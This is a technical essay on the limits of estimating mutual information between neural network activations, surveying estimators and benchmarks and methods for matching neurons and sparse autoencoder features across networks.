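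## Estimating mutual information from samples

Even when mutual information is finite and varies between networks, researchers have to estimate it from a sample of inputs. McAllester and Stratos proved that no estimator can guarantee that mutual information is large without assumptions about the distribution (*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, 2020).

Their main theorem is about lower bounds. Suppose a rule takes N sampled pairs and returns a number, and that for every possible distribution this number is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then, for samples of at least 50 pairs from any distribution, the rule returns at most

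2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 33 nats (47 bits), even if the true value is 500 nats or infinite. Certifying 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples, which is more than 13 million years of work at a million inputs per second. These figures are also optimistic, since the theorem only sets a ceiling and an actual rule may certify much less.

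### Why a sample cannot certify a large value

Suppose someone draws 1,000 items with replacement and they are all different. This would happen about 99.95% of the time with a collection of a billion equally likely items, and almost always with a collection of 10⁵⁰. The first collection has an entropy of 20.7 nats and the second has 115. A rule for estimating entropy that is reliable for the first collection cannot return more than 20.7 nats for such a sample, so it cannot return more when the sample comes from the second collection either.

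McAllester and Stratos generalise this argument. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a certified lower bound on mutual information is also one on entropy, and it is enough to limit the latter. (Binning extends the argument to continuous variables.)

Any discrete distribution with a very large number of values can be altered by keeping its kN² most probable values, for some number k, and replacing the rest with kN² new values that share the remaining probability equally. The altered distribution has 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).

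In both distributions, every value after the first kN² has probability at most 1/(kN²). A sample of N draws contains about N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any of these rare values occurs twice is at most about 1/(2k). If none of them repeats, the two distributions produce the same patterns of repeats with the same probabilities, and without further assumptions, that pattern is a sample's only evidence about entropy. A reliable rule must nearly always return at most ln(2kN²) for samples from the altered distribution, so it must nearly always do the same for samples from the original. With k = 34, the total chance of an exception is below 0.04, and ln(2kN²) is 2 ln N + 4.2, just under the limit in the theorem.

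The activations of large networks fit this description. Different inputs almost never produce the same pair of activation vectors, so a sample usually contains no repeats. Any estimate above the limit must rely on assumptions about how activations vary between the sampled points.

### How the main estimators work

The classic estimators rely on distances between samples. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each sampled pair (u,v), it finds the distance ε to the k-th nearest other pair, where k is a small number such as 3 and the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distances in u and in v. It then counts the samples that lie closer than ε in u alone, n_u, and in v alone, n_v. If U and V are unrelated, many samples are close in one variable but not in the other, so the counts are much larger than k. If U and V are strongly related, mostly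 the same few samples are close in both. The estimate is

ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_u + 1) + ψ(n_v + 1)] nats,

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm except for small numbers. Both counts are at least k − 1, so the estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), or roughly ln N. Nearest neighbours also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends KSG only up to about 20 dimensions, whereas a layer may have thousands of neurons.

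Neural estimators train an extra network, called a critic, to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. A true pair (u, v) consists of network A's activations u and network B's activations v on the same input. A shuffled pair takes u and v from different inputs. The critic gives each pair a score T(u, v). If P is the distribution of true pairs and Q is that of shuffled pairs, the mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q.

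MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, is based on an inequality proved by Donsker and Varadhan:

I(U;V) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T],

where E_P and E_Q are averages over true and shuffled pairs. To see why it holds, multiply the density of Q by e^T and rescale the result to get a new distribution R. The right-hand side equals the average of ln(R/Q) over true pairs. This falls short of the mutual information by exactly the divergence of P from R, which is never negative. The two sides are equal when T is ln(P/Q) plus any constant. MINE trains the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible, using sample averages in place of exact ones.

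The second average is hard to estimate because a few rare pairs with high scores can dominate it. McAllester and Stratos consider a critic that gives every sampled true pair a score of F and every sampled shuffled pair a score of 0. The formula then yields F, which can be as large as the critic allows. But a sample of N shuffled pairs has at least a one in four chance of missing a set of pairs with probability 1/N. If the critic would score the missed pairs at F, the exact average is at least e^F/N and the bound is at most F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N, so a cautious user could claim no more than ln N.

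*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) points out that MINE's estimate from samples is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that a moderate number of samples guarantees accuracy, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof. With the error corrected, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the limit on the critic's scores.

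The NWJ estimator, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids taking the logarithm of an average. Since ln z is never greater than z/e,

I(U;V) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[e^(T−1)].

Sample averages estimate both terms without bias, so for a fixed critic the expected value of the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information. But the estimate can vary enormously from one sample to the next.

InfoNCE turns estimation into a matching task. In a batch of K true pairs, the critic has to pick out, for each u_i, its partner v_i from all K candidates. With f for the critic's score, the estimate is the average over the batch of

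ln [ e^f(u_i,v_i) / ( (1/K) Σ_j e^f(u_i,v_j) ) ].

InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information, as Poole and colleagues first proved. It divides the score of each sample's true partner by the average score over a batch of K candidates, then averages the log of this ratio. The partner's own score is included in the batch average, so the ratio cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With a batch of 128, the maximum estimate is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits.

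The critic's design also affects the estimate. A joint critic processes u and v together, which takes K² evaluations for a batch of K pairs. A separable critic processes each activation vector once and multiplies the outputs, which takes 2K evaluations. In tests by Poole and colleagues, separable critics generally made NWJ worse, while InfoNCE depended less on the choice of critic.

McAllester and Stratos tested these estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables with known mutual information. They trained each critic for 3,000 steps with a new batch of 128 pairs at every step, and chose the settings that brought the final estimate closest to the true value.

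| True value (nats) | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 1.99 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 9.25 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 50.46 |

InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. MINE and NWJ can give higher values, but McAllester and Stratos report that both were highly unstable at large values and prone to numerical overflow. For two real networks, the true mutual information would be unknown, so nobody could tune the estimators' settings to match it.

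### Variance and self-consistency

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that NWJ would be unstable even with a perfect critic. For such a critic, e^(T−1) equals the density ratio r = P/Q. Over shuffled pairs, r has a mean of 1 and a variance of E_Q[r²] − 1, which equals E_P[r] − 1. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so E_P[r] is at least e^I, where I is the true mutual information in nats. With n shuffled pairs, therefore,

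variance of NWJ ≥ (e^I − 1)/n.

If the true value is 10 nats and n is 128, the variance is at least 172, so the standard deviation is at least 13 nats, which is larger than the true value. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 nat would take at least 22,000 shuffled pairs for a true value of 10 nats, and at least 485 million for 20 nats.

Song and Ermon proved that, for MINE with an optimal critic, n times the variance tends to at least e^I − 1 as the sample size n grows. An imperfect critic can have a lower variance, but it gives a looser bound. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits the critic's scores in the average over independently drawn pairs. On one benchmark, its variance was nearly a hundred times lower than NWJ's, with a similar bias.

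They also proposed three self-consistency tests, which check an estimator without needing to know the true value:

- **Independence.** The estimate should be zero for independent variables.
- **Data processing.** Computing functions of the variables should not raise the estimate, and adding those functions alongside the originals should leave it about the same.
- **Additivity.** Two independent copies of a pair of variables should have twice the estimate of one.

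Song and Ermon applied the tests to images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. X was an image and Y was its top rows. For data processing, they paired two copies of the image with Y and a version of Y with three fewer rows. For additivity, they used two independent images.

No method passed all three tests (independence, data processing and additivity). InfoNCE and SMILE did well on independence and data processing, while MINE failed the data processing test on MNIST. InfoNCE, SMILE and MINE all failed additivity unless Y had very few rows. With many rows, they gave about the same estimate for two images as for one. A generative method, which modelled the distributions with variational autoencoders, was nearly perfect on additivity but failed independence and did poorly on data processing for CIFAR-10.

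These tests resemble a comparison of networks more than most benchmarks do, because Y is an exact function of X. InfoNCE's ceiling of ln K could explain why it fails the additivity test. If the top rows of one image already identify it within the batch, the estimate is close to ln K, and a second image can barely raise it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out guarantees that hold for every distribution, but an estimator can be accurate without such a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos proposed an estimator of this kind, called the difference of entropies. It trains one model of U alone and another that predicts U from V, then subtracts the second model's average log loss from the first's. In the test with normal variables, it gave 4.19, 18.38 and 104.18 nats for true values of 4.13, 18.41 and 106.29. These estimates used Gaussian models, which had the correct form, but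 logistic models did about equally well.

On text, the estimator gave about 55 bits of mutual information for English sentences and their German translations, and 120 bits for pairs of related news articles. For shuffled pairs, it gave about −2.5 bits, which is an error because the true value is zero and mutual information is never negative.

A model's true average loss is never lower than the entropy, and a sample gives a good estimate of that loss if individual losses are bounded. Each term in the estimate is therefore a reliable upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. For example, if network A's activations were an encrypted copy of B's, no practical model could predict one from the other without the key, so the estimate would be near zero even though the mutual information would be at its maximum.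 McAllester and Stratos similarly argue that certifying a high entropy would amount to proving that no future model could predict the data much better than current ones.

The error can also go in the other direction when both networks are deterministic. If A's activations are continuous and B's activations determine them exactly, the second model's loss can fall without limit as its predictions get more precise. The mutual information then has no finite true value, so the estimate depends on how good the model is.

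Other estimators get around the theorem by assuming structure. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) assumes that what two variables share has few dimensions, even if the variables themselves have many. In one test, each pair consisted of two different MNIST digits of the same class, one rotated and scaled and the other covered in noise. The two images shared only their class, which is 3.3 bits of information. About 512 samples were enough to detect the dependence, although each image had 784 pixels.

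This assumption is reasonable for two pictures that share only a label, but much less plausible for two networks that process the same picture, because their activations may share nearly every detail of it. Assuming that the networks share only a few concepts would also presuppose part of what the comparison is meant to test.

*Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) assumes instead that recorded neurons respond independently once the stimulus is fixed. This allows estimates for large populations of neurons, and the remaining uncertainty about the stimulus shrinks exponentially as the population grows. Mutual information with the stimulus therefore approaches the entropy of the stimulus, the same maximum that deterministic networks reach on a finite dataset.

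### Estimators of 2025 and 2026

MIST (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) is a neural network that takes a whole sample as input and returns an estimate of mutual information. Gritsai and colleagues trained it on 625,000 samples from synthetic distributions with known mutual information. Each sample had 10 to 500 pairs, and the data had 2 to 32 dimensions.

It was much more accurate than earlier methods on such small samples. With 300 to 500 pairs, its mean squared error was 0.28 on families of distributions seen in training, compared with 27 for KSG. On new families from the same generator, it was 8.8, compared with 43. A mean squared error of 8.8 corresponds to an error of about 3 nats, which is large when the true values averaged 4.6. A few large errors account for most of it, since the median squared error was 0.16.

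On MNIST images that Gritsai and colleagues had first compressed, MIST roughly satisfied Song and Ermon's independence test but failed their data-processing and additivity tests, where its results were inconsistent and varied widely.

The argument behind the theorem also applies to MIST. An ideally trained version would return the average true mutual information among all training distributions that could have produced the sample. If a low-entropy and a high-entropy distribution produce the same sample, MIST gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate depends on the mixture of distributions used in training. Gritsai and colleagues note that its predictions stay within the range seen in training, where the highest value was about 43 nats. It would therefore return a modest finite number even for two networks with infinite mutual information.

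Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of estimators in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. They tested nearest-neighbour methods, critics and generative models, and found that each kind did best in some settings. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions, and the generative method performed best on large mutual information values in high dimensions.

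The generative method, MINDE, trains a diffusion model to remove noise from U, both with and without access to V, and estimates mutual information from the differences between the two sets of predictions. For correlated normal variables with 64 dimensions and a true value of 128 nats, it estimated about 100 nats. Foresti and colleagues then converted every coordinate to a uniform distribution, and the estimate fell to 50 nats, although the true value was still 128 because the conversion is invertible. Real estimates therefore lack the invariance of exact mutual information, and a difference between two estimates may come from the shape of the activations' distribution alone.

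Limited numerical precision also makes high mutual information hard to estimate. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, a small error in ρ changes the mutual information I by about e^(2I) times that error when I is large. Single-precision numbers have about seven digits, and a correlation of 0.999999 already gives 6.56 nats. Slightly higher correlations are hard to tell apart from 1, although mutual information grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Foresti and colleagues saw estimates level off near 6.56 nats, particularly in low dimensions, whichever estimator they used.

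Estimates on high-dimensional data depend heavily on preprocessing. In one experiment, Foresti and colleagues paired different CIFAR-10 images of the same class, so the true mutual information was at most 2.3 nats. Estimation on raw pixels failed completely. After a trained image network reduced each picture to 16 numbers, KSG was accurate to within 0.01 nats, and MINE and InfoNCE to within 0.03.

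These features have no more mutual information with the class than the pixels do. The estimators did better on the features because the image network had made the class easy to find. High estimates for trained layers may therefore reflect useful processing that exact mutual information does not measure, but how much of that processing an estimate reflects depends on the estimator.

Newer estimators do better on this kind of benchmark. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) introduces a variant of InfoNCE and tests it on normal variables, MNIST images and language model embeddings of film reviews. With batches of 64, ordinary InfoNCE cannot give an estimate above 6 bits. At that batch size, the variant tracked true values from 2 to 10 bits more closely than the other estimators tested.

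*Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) compares estimators on vectors from two language models, again for pairs of film reviews, and their ranking differed between the two models. In a test with Llama-3 vectors where the true value was about 2.1, the estimates ranged from 0.91 to 2.01, and the paper's own method came closest. In a test with BERT vectors where the true value was about 1.5, that method gave 1.22, while MINE was more accurate at 1.42.

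Dividing mutual information by an estimated entropy would put results on a common scale, and *NMINE* (2026) does this more accurately than a method based on KSG. But its main tests used normal variables with one to eight dimensions, which are much simpler than the activations of whole layers.

### Two networks with the same true value

The benchmarks all have finite true mutual information, which varies between tests. For two deterministic networks, the true value is usually infinite or equal to the entropy of the inputs, so differences between estimates must come from something other than the true value.

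In the earlier example with three coin flips, network A has 3 bits of mutual information both with an exact copy of itself and with network B, which scrambles what A stores plainly. Someone could estimate both values using InfoNCE with a simple critic. Each unit takes the value −1 or 1, and the critic multiplies each unit of one network by each unit of the other, then adds up the products using trained weights.

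For A and its copy, the critic can give large positive weights to the products of matching units, so that identical pictures score highest. With a batch of 128, the expected estimate approaches 2.96 bits. For A and B, each unit of A is independent of each unit of B, so each product averages zero for both true and shuffled pairs. Because the log of an average exponential is at least the average score, the expected estimate cannot exceed zero for any choice of weights. A critic with a hidden layer could unscramble B and reach 2.96 bits too, so the gap of nearly 3 bits comes entirely from the critic.

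The InfoNCE estimate also depends on batch size. If both networks are injective and a critic matches their activations perfectly, InfoNCE returns ln K for any batch of K different inputs, which is the entropy of the batch. Doubling the batch adds 1 bit, even for two untrained networks, so comparing scores from studies with different batch sizes would be a mistake.

MINDE brings back the problem of choosing a noise level. Foresti and colleagues explain that its diffusion model never receives clean data, so in practice it estimates the mutual information between slightly noisy copies of the variables. For two networks whose exact mutual information is infinite, the estimate would depend on the smallest amount of noise used, much as it does when researchers add noise to the activations or bin them.

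Song and Ermon accept that a mutual information estimate that is wrong by a constant factor can still guide training. Such an estimate might also be useful for ranking pairs of networks, but only if their true values differ. If the true values are all equal, an accurate estimator would produce a tie, so any ranking comes from the estimator's errors. Tschannen and colleagues saw the same effect during training, when estimates for their invertible encoders rose although the true value could not.

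The ranking might still agree with a sensible judgement about shared concepts, because a simple critic can more easily match networks that arrange their information similarly, as it did for A and its copy. But the score is informative only because the critic is restricted. A more powerful critic would estimate mutual information better and remove the difference.

Low estimates from MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE cannot rule out a shared concept either, because all three aim at lower bounds. Ruling out sharing requires an upper bound. Poole and colleagues describe one for cases where the distribution of V given U is known:

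I(U;V) ≤ average over u of the divergence of p(v|u) from q(v),

where q can be any distribution over V. Nobody knows this conditional distribution for the activations of two ordinary networks. But if network B has built-in noise of a known form, the distribution of its activations given the input is known, so the formula limits I(X;Z_B), and with it I(Z_A;Z_B) if B's noise is independent of A. An estimate of this bound could then be good evidence that two noisy networks do not share a concept that would require more information. Poole and colleagues found, however, that a version of the bound that builds q from the other samples in a batch is itself inaccurate when the batch is too small.

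## Single neurons and binary features: where mutual information can be measured

Most of the problems with comparing whole layers ease when we compare one unit of network A with one unit of network B. The simplest case is a pair of on/off features, U and V. Each has at most 1 bit of entropy, so their mutual information is at most 1 bit. It also isn't fixed at the entropy of the inputs, because an on/off feature gives the same value to many inputs.

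Estimating it takes only four counts: how often both features are on, only U is, only V is, and neither is. Suppose each feature is active half the time and the two agree on 80% of inputs. Each way of agreeing then has probability 0.4 and each way of disagreeing has 0.1, whereas independence would give all four outcomes 0.25. So

I(U;V) = 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.28 bits.

With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is about 0.008 bits. The limit McAllester and Stratos proved does not prevent this measurement, because it restricts only claims of much more than 1 bit.

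Fixing the units in advance also rules out scrambling them together. The only invertible recodings of an on/off feature are leaving it unchanged and swapping its two values. In the earlier three-bit example, the mutual information between whole layers was at its maximum despite the scrambling, but it was zero for every pair of single units.

Real-valued activations still have to be thresholded or binned, because even a single neuron usually takes a different value on every input in a dataset. But comparing one neuron with another requires few enough bins that a sample of ordinary size can fill them.

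### From matching neurons to matching learned features

Li and colleagues took this approach in 2015 with four image classifiers, each about 59% accurate. They measured the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the same layer of another. One matching method gave each neuron its most correlated partner, even if several neurons shared that partner. The other paired neurons one to one to maximize the total correlation.

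Li and colleagues repeated the one-to-one matching with mutual information. They sampled 60,000 activations and divided each neuron's range into bins that each held 5% of its values, plus an extra bin for values at or near zero. With at most 21 bins per neuron, no pair could score above 4.4 bits, and the joint histogram had over 130 samples per cell on average. Seven of the eight best first-layer pairs were the same as with correlation, so they concluded that correlation was adequate.

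Almost any measure would have picked out the best first-layer pairs, since their correlations were close to 1. Deeper layers were harder to match. In the first layer, 17% of one network's neurons had no partner in the other network correlated above 0.5. That share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

For on/off features, correlation has a mathematical advantage over mutual information. It is zero exactly when two such features are independent, so it detects any relationship between them that mutual information would. It also has a sign, which mutual information lacks.

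Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to compare one by one. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives this as a reason to compare features from sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and writes each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers call each direction, together with its weight on each input, a feature. The weight is zero on most inputs, so a feature has a natural "off" state.

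Recent work matches these features by direction or correlation, not by mutual information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network from different random seeds. They paired features one to one by the cosine of the angle between their directions, first using the directions that read features from the activations, then the directions that write them back. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this rule, two autoencoders shared 42% of their features in the small language model Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B.

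Two separately trained networks have different activation spaces, so cosines can't compare directions across them. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) therefore used correlation in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of language models and kept the neurons that were each other's most correlated partner across the two models. Untrained networks produced very few such matches, so the method does not find many matches in just any pair of networks.

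Another approach is to learn one dictionary for several networks at once. Features in *SharedSAE* were 1.8 times as correlated across models as features from separate autoencoders matched afterwards. However, SharedSAE's training rewards this agreement, so the higher correlation is partly a result of the method.

A similar tool, the crosscoder, has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains that researchers compare the size of a feature's decoder vector in each model to see whether the feature is shared or specific to one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a standard crosscoder as biased towards shared features. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), a standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their directions in the two models were nearly unrelated. Unrelated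 directions are weaker evidence against sharing here than within one network, because separately trained models need not use the same coordinates.

### Rare features, opposites and companions

Even with perfect estimates, mutual information between single features has three faults as a measure of shared concepts. The table shows them with five pairs of features. "Normalised" means divided by the entropy of one feature; the two features in each row have equal entropy.

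| Pair of features | Mutual information (bits) | Normalised | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match, each active on 0.1% of inputs | 0.011 | 1 | 1 |
| Each active on 0.1% of inputs, half of those in common | 0.004 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Each active half the time, agreeing on 80% of inputs | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| "Dog" and "not dog", each active half the time | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "Dog" and "leash", each active half the time, agreeing on 90% of inputs | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

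The perfect match scores about 24 times lower than the pair that disagrees on a fifth of all inputs, because a feature that is almost always off has very little entropy. Such rarely active features are common in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Features that reappeared in nearly every run were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and features that reappeared in almost none were active on 0.18%. A perfect match scores only 0.041 bits at the first rate and 0.019 bits at the second.

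Rare features also need larger samples. A feature active on 0.1% of inputs appears about ten times in a sample of 10,000, so even for a perfect match, the standard error is more than a quarter of the score. With a million inputs, it falls below 3%.

Mutual information also can't distinguish a feature from its negation. If network A has a unit for "dog" and network B has one for everything except dogs, each unit determines the other, so they score the same as two identical dog units. That score is arguably right, since the next layer can turn either unit into the other by reversing a weight and adjusting its bias. Both networks do represent, in the working sense, whether there is a dog. But copying the label "dog" from A's unit to B's would be a mistake, because B's unit is active when there is no dog.

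The sign of the correlation resolves such cases if researchers keep it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) matches features by the absolute value of the cosine, so two features that push the activations in opposite directions can count as a match. Some of the supposedly shared features in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* had exactly opposite directions.

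Whether two features are opposites can also depend on the dataset. If half the pictures show a dog and the other half a cat, a "cat" feature is the same as "not dog", so the "cat" and "dog" features have 1 bit of mutual information. If a third of the pictures show dogs, a third cats and a third neither, the value drops to 0.25 bits.

The dog and leash features have 0.53 bits of mutual information because dogs and leashes usually appear in the same pictures. This is nearly twice the mutual information between two dog detectors that agree on 80% of inputs. Correlation has the same fault, since it is also higher for the dog and leash features than for the two dog detectors.

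### What normalisation and new inputs can fix

Dividing mutual information by entropy gives a perfect match a score of 1, however rare the feature is, but imperfect matches remain hard to rank. In the table, the rare pair with half its activations in common has a higher normalised score than the frequent pair that agrees on 80% of inputs, but a lower correlation. Neither order is obviously right, because the ranking depends on how much credit two features should get for being off at the same time.

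If the two features have different entropies, the normalised score also depends on which entropy you divide by. Suppose "dog" is active on half of inputs and "dalmatian" on 1%, all of them dogs. The score is 0.12 if you divide by the smaller entropy and 0.01 if you divide by the larger.

Normalisation can also give a coincidence a perfect score. Suppose a feature is active exactly once in a sample of 10,000 inputs, and another network has 16,384 features that are each active once at random. On average, 1.6 of those features will be active on the same input as the first and get a normalised score of 1. Requiring a minimum number of activations, or comparing with shuffled inputs, would guard against this. Dividing by entropy also doesn't solve the problems of negation and co-occurrence.

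Removing the effect of co-occurrence requires different inputs. Suppose a researcher adds pictures of dogs without leashes and leashes without dogs until all four combinations are equally common. The mutual information between the dog and leash features then falls from 0.53 bits to zero. Two dog detectors that still agree on 80% of the new pictures still have 0.28 bits of mutual information, so they now correctly rank above the dog and leash features.

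*SharedSAE* used a check of this kind on language models. For each of 13 families of concepts, the researchers wrote eight matched pairs of texts and looked for features that responded in the right direction in all four models. They then checked each feature's strongest activations on separate text, and discarded most of the candidates because those activations followed a related topic instead of the concept.

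This remedy depends on the researcher suspecting the right correlated feature. Someone who thinks of leashes may not think of grass or the way owners frame photographs of their pets. Some correlated features, such as dogs and fur, are also hard to separate, and edited pictures that separate them may be so unusual that the units respond differently than they would to ordinary pictures. New inputs also don't show whether later layers use the two features in the same way.

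### Intervening on the features

An intervention test changes a feature and measures the effect on later layers. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied this test to vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. Li trained sparse autoencoders from different seeds on the same layer and matched their features by direction. For each pair, Li removed one feature from the layer's activations, recorded the change in the encoder's output, and repeated this with the matching feature. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

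Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 matched pairs passed. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed, so close agreement in direction was often not enough to pass.

A formula in the same paper shows what on/off mutual information leaves out. At the edited layer, the squared difference between the two features' contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

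1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the directions that the features add, ρ is the cosine between their weights across inputs, and r is the second feature's overall strength divided by the first's. Mutual information between the on/off features depends only on when they are active, which only partly determines ρ. Suppose two features are always active together and add the same direction, with the second always twice as strong as the first. Their normalised mutual information is 1, but the error is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, well above the limit of 0.25 for passing.

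Removing features should also distinguish "dog" from "not dog", because the two removals affect how the network processes different pictures. It can distinguish "dog" from "leash" too, unless the later layers use both for the same purpose, such as predicting that the picture shows a pet.

Li's test is easier than comparing two networks. Both autoencoders describe the same encoder, so their effects appear in the same output space and Li can subtract one from the other. The evidence for matching effects across language models is weaker. *SharedSAE* scored its shared features on how they relate to each model's input and output, and these scores correlated between models at only 0.52 and 0.48 on average. Interventions also don't identify the concept a feature represents. Li couldn't determine whether features that passed also kept the same name, because the available object labels covered too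 few features.

### Concepts spread over many units

None of these remedies helps if a concept has no single unit to compare. Suppose network A has 16 independent units with standard normal activations, and each of network B's 16 units is an equally weighted combination of all of A's, with signs chosen so that B's units are also independent. Each unit in A then has a correlation of ±0.25 and mutual information of about 0.05 bits with each unit in B. Yet a linear map recovers A's activations exactly from B's, so a next layer could use either set equally well.

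Splitting a feature has a similar effect. If A has a "dog" feature that is active half the time and B has separate features for small and large dogs, each active on a quarter of inputs, then "dog" shares only 0.31 bits of mutual information with each of B's features, although the two together determine it. *SharedSAE* found a real case of splitting, in which two features responded to the word "United".

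Li and colleagues found signs in their image classifiers that what one neuron represents in one network can be spread across several neurons in another. They predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in another, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. When the penalty struck a good balance between accuracy and simplicity, each prediction used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, so the low correlations there might reflect different concepts or a failure to find the right map.

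Features from sparse autoencoders can be spread out too. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even when individual features did not reappear from one run to the next, they lay in much the same subspace. This suggests that the autoencoders divided the same region of activation space in different ways. But the subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, and even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably.

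*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which an autoencoder trained on a random part of the data should learn the same features as one trained on all of it. One condition is that every optimal solution contains the same features, apart from their order. This condition fails when there are several equally good ways to divide a subspace. In that case, the lack of a matching feature in the other autoencoder is only weak evidence that the underlying information isn't shared.

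Larger networks may spread more of their features across neurons. Dravid and colleagues compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that the number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matches, so the matched share would fall to about 40% of what it was. They explain this with a model in which large networks represent many additional features as mixtures across neurons, and each network mixes them differently.

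Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare how two networks carry out a task without matching their units. They alter parts of each network that don't matter for the task, then test whether the altered versions resemble their own original more than they resemble the other network. A score near 1 means this comparison does not distinguish the two networks. On the task of working out who receives an object in a sentence, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.13 against each other on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The method can handle representations spread across units, but it requires a specific task and prior knowledge of which parts of each network perform it.

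Measuring mutual information between groups of units would also capture concepts spread across several units, but it has the same problems as measuring it between whole layers. With ten on/off units on each side, the table of counts grows from four cells to more than a million, and the maximum score rises from 1 bit to 10. Scrambling the ten units within a group would again leave the score unchanged.

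## Why other information quantities inherit the problem

Networks often spread a concept over many units, so a test of shared concepts has to work on whole layers. Alternatives to raw mutual information for this purpose include normalised versions of it, versions tied to a named concept, and quantities based on a variable that both networks determine. Almost all of them are still unchanged by invertible recoding, and this alone makes them constant for injective networks.

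Let s be any score of the joint distribution of Z_A and Z_B that stays the same under invertible recoding of either side. If both networks are injective on the inputs, the maps f and g have inverses on the activations that occur. Applying f⁻¹ to A's activations and g⁻¹ to B's gives back the input on both sides, and both steps are invertible recodings. Therefore

s(Z_A,Z_B) = s(f⁻¹(Z_A),g⁻¹(Z_B)) = s(X,X).

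Neither network appears in s(X,X), so every pair of injective networks, trained or not, gets the same score on the same inputs. The proof doesn't use any property of entropy, so it also applies to maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any function of A's activations can have with any function of B's. That correlation is 1 for every such pair. Showing A one photograph of each scene, X, and B another, X′, doesn't help either, because the same steps give s(X,X′), which depends only on the photographs.

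Kornblith and colleagues proved a linear version of this result. If a layer has at least n neurons and its activation vectors for n inputs are linearly independent, some invertible matrix turns them into the activation vectors of any other such layer of the same width. An index that ignores invertible linear maps therefore can't distinguish the two layers. This matters because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples. With 10,000 inputs, the linear result applies only to layers with at least 10,000 neurons. A score that ignores every invertible recoding can fail with just one neuron, because a neuron with random weights usually gives each input in a dataset a different activation.

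### Normalised scores and named concepts

For discrete inputs and injective networks, I(Z_A;Z_B), H(Z_A), H(Z_B) and the joint entropy all equal H(X). Dividing mutual information by any of these entropies, or by their average, therefore gives 1. For continuous inputs, the ratio is infinity over infinity, which is undefined.

Naming a concept looks more promising. Instead of asking how much information two networks have in common, one could choose a property C and ask how much each has about it. But recoding one side of the pair is enough to show that

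I(Z_A;C) = I(X;C),

and the same holds for B. The two networks always tie with each other and with the raw input. On a finite dataset, C need not even be meaningful. Suppose someone flips a coin for each of 60,000 pictures and keeps the list of results. The picture determines its entry in the list, so any injective network has about 1 bit of information about the coin flips, just as it has 1 bit about whether there is a dog if half the pictures show one.

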